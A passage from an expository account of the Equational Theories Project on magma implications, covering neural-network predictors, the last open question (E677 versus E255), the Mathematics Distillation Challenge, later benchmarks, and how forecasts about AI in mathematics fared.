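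Tao had suggested a better control, which was to keep the implication graph but shuffle which law belongs to which point. If the network did just as well on the shuffled version, its success could not depend on the content of the laws. Another participant, Daniel Weber, also objected that completely random answers were the wrong comparison. Brox agreed and said he would fix it soon, but Bolan and colleagues write that nobody has yet run the experiment.

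They argue instead that transitivity alone probably cannot explain the result, because deriving the whole graph takes about 600,000 answers and the network did well with 220,000 chosen at random. But a sample of that size includes each law about 47 times as the first of the pair and 47 times as the second. This is enough to estimate how many laws each one implies and how many imply it, and those estimates alone could give good predictions.

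Adam Topaz, another participant, ran a test that avoids this problem. He trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, only on pairs from a random 75% of the laws. It was about 97% accurate both on pairs with one law it had not seen and on pairs with two. It could not have memorised anything about the unseen laws, so it must have learned something from the equations. What it learned may be fairly simple. Tao suspected that Brox's network relied mostly on the number of variables, since a law with few variables rarely implies one with more.

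Neither network settled any implications, because their answers came without proofs or counterexamples for Lean to check. Although Brox and Vaquerizo-Villar's network was 99.7% accurate, its 66,000 errors are about 180 times the 362 questions that were still open when they took their data from the project. Topaz's network only agreed with participants about the implications they had already conjectured to be false.

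A neural network's predictions could still help researchers studying the 57,882 laws of order 5 decide whether to look first for a proof with Prover9 or for a counterexample with Mace4. An ordinary Python program can also make such predictions. Tao (2026), in *An implication predictor*, produced one that is about 98% accurate on random pairs of laws. He used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score.

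### The dispute over the word "AI"

On 30 April 2025, a Quanta Magazine article said that some participants in the project "used AI" while others worked by hand, and called the project a glimmer of what AI-assisted mathematical research would look like. Monticone (2025), in *Quanta Magazine Article (2025-04-30)*, objected that many readers would take "AI" to mean machine learning, which had played little or no direct role in finding or formalising the proofs. Participants had discussed a similar problem twelve days earlier, when Dvořák (2025) pointed out a sentence in an outside paper that did not seem right.

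Monticone accepted that people generally call theorem provers "symbolic AI", meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. Dvořák agreed that they are AI but not machine learning. Tao wrote to the article's author, who told him she had meant AI in the broad sense. He thought the beginning of the article made this clear but that passages quoted out of context could mislead. She said she would try to have it updated. Tao still uses the broad sense in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, where he calls provers "good old fashioned AI".

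AI in the broad sense completed the list of true implications within ten days, while the only direct contribution to the mathematics from AI in the narrow sense was the guess about E3523. The program that checked the small multiplication tables settled more of the 22 million questions than all the provers did, but it doesn't clearly count as AI in either sense.

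## What later AI systems did, and how the forecasts fared

By the time much stronger language models came out, the project had almost nothing left to solve. Bolan and colleagues leave open only whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) (E677) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x (E255) for finite magmas, and the mirror image of that question. A greedy construction had already refuted the implication for infinite magmas.

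### The last open question

In a finite magma that obeys E677, if y ◇ a = y ◇ b, then a = b. Under E677, every element x equals y ◇ z for some z, so multiplying on the left by y reaches every element. On a finite set, this means that no two elements give the same result.

Now suppose some w satisfies w ◇ x = x. Setting y = w in E677 gives x = w ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ w)). Since x = w ◇ x, we can cancel w to get x = x ◇ (x ◇ w). Setting y = x in E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)), and comparing the last two equations gives w = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. The assumption w ◇ x = x then becomes ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = x, which is E255.

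A counterexample must therefore contain an element x that never appears in its own column of the multiplication table. The column has as many entries as the magma has elements, so some other value must appear in it twice.

Linear magmas cannot do this. Suppose x ◇ y = ax + by, and rows y and z have the same entry in column x. Then ay = az, so the two rows agree in every column, and we can replace z with y wherever z is a left factor. E677 gives both x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) and x = z ◇ (x ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ z)), and the replacement turns the second equation into x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ z)). Cancelling the left factors leaves y = z, so y and z are the same row. *Equation 677*, a chapter of the project's blueprint, uses a similar argument to rule out magmas made by adding a linear second coordinate to one that already obeys both laws.

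The participants had almost only linear magmas. Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, opened a forum thread on the question on 5 December 2024, and the next day Ibrahim Tencer asked whether anyone knew of a nonlinear magma obeying E677. Douglas McNeil tried erasing entries from known tables and refilling them, a method that had worked for E854. He got the original table back when he erased only a few entries, but when he erased more, the table failed in too many connected places to repair.

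Participants later built a magma with 496 elements in which a column does repeat a value, by combining number systems with 31 and 16 elements. But every element satisfies x ◇ x = x, so the magma obeys E255. In December 2025 Rudi Schneider found smaller examples, with 49 and 77 elements, in which some elements do not satisfy x ◇ x = x. Matthew Bolan noticed that a single element generates the whole 77-element magma. This was encouraging because an element that breaks E255 also breaks it inside the magma it generates, so the search could concentrate on magmas generated by a single element.

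The same month, Alex Meiburg reported the first attempts with a newer AI system in Brox's thread on the subject. He and at least one other person had tried Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, without success. Meiburg had given it hints in several ways, including what the participants knew about cancellation and linear magmas, but it did not use them effectively. He thought the question suited it badly because there is little to prove until one has the right multiplication table, and the proof is trivial after that. He did not say how many attempts were made or how long they ran, so it is unclear how much effort went into them.

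In early 2026, David Renshaw and George Tsoukalas constructed, with "some AI help", six more magmas with repeated values in a column. These had 55 to 176 elements, and Bruno Le Floch had already found the smallest. None was a counterexample, and the question was still open in March, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

On 7 December 2026, two years after Tao opened the thread, David Roberts announced on his blog that there are finite magmas that obey E677 but not E255 (*Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!*, theHigherGeometer, 2026). The implication is therefore false for finite magmas, as Meiburg had expected, and so is its mirror image. This completes the finite implication graph.

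### A contest for cheap models

Brox had also asked whether someone could redo the whole project with newer AI. Shreyas Srinivas thought this would be painful, and Tao suggested trying the implications that had stayed open longest. In March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a larger experiment with a different aim, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. Contestants had to compress the project's findings into a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes that would help a cheap language model decide whether one law implies another.

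An example in the launch post is whether the law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w implies x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. It does not. One counterexample has five elements 0, a, b, p and q, with a ◇ a = p, p ◇ b = q and every other product equal to 0. The first law holds because both sides are always 0. The left side is 0 because y ◇ z must be 0, p or q, and multiplying by any of these on the right gives 0. The right side is 0 because z ◇ w is p only when w = a and q only when w = b, and p ◇ a and q ◇ b are both 0. The second law fails at x = y = a and z = b, where the left side is 0 and the right side is q.

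Cheap models answered about 50% of such questions correctly, no better than chance, and early cheat sheets raised this to 55–60%. In the first stage, each contestant submitted one sheet for three fixed models without tools. Afterwards Tao wrote, in a post reproduced on bubbles.town, that several sheets let the models guess with "reasonable accuracy".

*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, by the contestant Debtirtha Saha, describes a sheet that replaced free reasoning with a fixed procedure. The sheet listed nine magmas and an easy test for each. For example, the operation x ◇ y = x obeys a law exactly when both sides start with the same variable. The model had to answer no if any of the nine obeyed the first law but not the second, and yes otherwise. The sheet averaged 57.7% and came 85th out of 1,061. Its results were unreliable because the models often made mistakes in carrying out the tests, though a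 short program could run the procedure perfectly.

In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tested more than 40 prompts over five weeks, mainly on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% without a sheet and 79.25% with the best one. Cázares concludes that the ceiling for a single prompt is somewhere between 60% and 79%. Adding material often lowered the score, and the longest prompt scored 54% on a smaller sample.

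On the official benchmark, the best prompt scored only 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% scored without a sheet. Cázares attributes the drop to a different mix of problems and says the official sample had 20 problems. But a score of 55.5% is impossible on 20 yes-or-no problems. It matches 222 correct answers out of 400, the size of Cázares's own set, so the two runs may have used the same problems and differed only in how they ran the model.

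These results don't measure the strongest models. According to Cázares, the best of the 25 models on the official benchmark answered 90.2% of the hard problems correctly with no cheat sheet. Tao wrote at the launch that frontier systems could settle many of these problems, but he wanted cheap models because the frontier ones were expensive and gave little insight into where their answers came from.

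A yes-or-no test is also a poor way to find out what a new model could have done in 2024, because the answers have been public since then. A language model may have learned them during training, so if it did well on the original 22 million questions today, we couldn't tell how much it had worked out without them. A similar problem affected one contestant's sheet, which scored 99.0% on one public set of 200 hard problems but 56.3% on another set, presumably because the contestant had fitted it to the first.

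### Proofs, and laws that nobody had settled

The second stage of the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* required a proof or counterexample that Lean could check. Contestants submitted Python programs, which could call a modest language model. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that solved 199 of the 200 problems and tied for sixth place. The program tries small multiplication tables, substitutes into the given law, derives new equations and then runs larger searches. It calls the language model only if all of these fail.

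When Kissas switched off the language model and ran the program again, it solved the same 199 problems, half of them in under three seconds each. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes another entry, which uses superposition (the main rule in Vampire) and a search through families of magmas. So two years after the project began, ordinary search was still enough for nearly all problems of this kind.

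Rózsa was much less successful when every counterexample was infinite. Kissas also tested it on 821 false implications from the original project, nearly all of which hold for finite magmas. It solved 147, every time with the same infinite magma or its mirror image. A language model might help here by inventing a construction that the programmer had not supplied.

*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on laws with at least five operations that no finite magma with more than one element obeys. For each law, the solver must either prove that no infinite magma obeys it or construct one that does. The strongest reasoning model tested found 14% of the proofs and none of the constructions.

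Theorem provers also did badly. In eight configurations, they resolved 2.2% of a pool of 4,141 laws, and using twenty times as much computing added only 0.6 percentage points. We can't compare this directly with the model's 14%, because we can't tell which laws need a proof until we know their answers, and most of the pool was still unresolved.

ALPS is the closest thing to a fair retest with newer models, because Xie and colleagues can always generate new laws after a model is trained, so it cannot have memorised the answers. They replace one occurrence of a variable in a known law with a product of that variable and another, and keep the result only if a prover can show that no finite magma with more than one element satisfies it. But ALPS deliberately selects for difficulty, and many of the project's hard refutations have finite counterexamples, so a model that scores low on ALPS could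 still have been useful on those refutations.

A month after ALPS, *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional program to build infinite magmas for 600 laws from the ALPS pool. The elements of these magmas are trees, and the product of two trees is normally the pair of them. If every product were a pair, the law would fail, so the program works through the law symbolically to find where the product has to be something else. It then writes a Lean proof that these exceptions never conflict and that the law holds. The same method settled 28 of a list of 96 order-5 laws that the project had left open.

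Zhao and colleagues supplied the type of construction that had been missing for those laws, and their program could then apply it hundreds of times. The general provers did not have a suitable one, and the language model did not invent one.

### What people expected, and what happened

Language models advanced much faster in the rest of mathematics. Tao's early forecasts were fairly good. In a 2023 essay, he predicted that AI of 2026, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. In a 2024 interview with Scientific American, he said he expected AI to become a useful "co-pilot" for mathematicians within three years, or by 2027. He later dated this change to 2025, earlier than he had forecast.

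By 2026, AI was doing more than a co-pilot would. According to Xie and colleagues, a general-purpose reasoning model resolved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture that year, a geometry problem that had been open for about eighty years. In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reported on the reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The announcement started a debate over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

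It is harder to judge whether AI has become "trustworthy," as Tao forecast in 2023. Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends to respond that the problem is too hard or to make up a solution or citation. Developers get better results by using other models to check the first model's work and prompt it to continue. AI used this way is a capable co-author, but its proofs still need checking, preferably with a tool like Lean.

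Tao was less successful at predicting which problems AI would solve. In October 2024, while the project was running, he doubted that AI would succeed on the hardest problems and favoured giving it many shallower ones. He was still arguing for the shallower problems when he launched the challenge in March 2026. The Navier–Stokes announcement came less than six months later. On equational laws, which offered millions of shallower problems, provers and other search programs did most of the work.

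He also had a reason for his preference that does not depend on what AI can solve. On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes was becoming "increasingly realistic", and he worried that it might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He thought the answer itself would change little in weather prediction or other applications, and that much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would develop while working towards it. OpenAI's success does not refute this, because whether he was right depends on what mathematicians learn from the solution.

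The boldest forecast came from the AI researchers Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy. According to the 2024 interview, they expected mathematics to be "solved" within two to three years, in the way chess is. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the problem, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is apt but does not quite support Wu and Szegedy's forecast, because the best players could still win games against the top programs for several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

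In slides from October 2026, Tao wrote of "proof abundance" but added that most frontier problems remain unsolved. This alone does not make the forecast wrong, since people call chess solved because no human can beat the programs, even though the programs do not play perfectly. A better test is whether AI can find the proofs that mathematicians find. In the second round of First Proof, a 2026 test of ten research problems, the best public system solved six or seven. So Wu and Szegedy were too optimistic if they meant the end of 2026, though by then their forecast looked much less unreasonable than it had in 2024.

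In December 2025 Tao also wrote that he could imagine modern AI tools playing a more prominent role in similar projects. Kissas's program did not need its language model to solve 199 problems, which looks like evidence against that forecast, but Kissas acknowledges that AI assistants helped to write the code.
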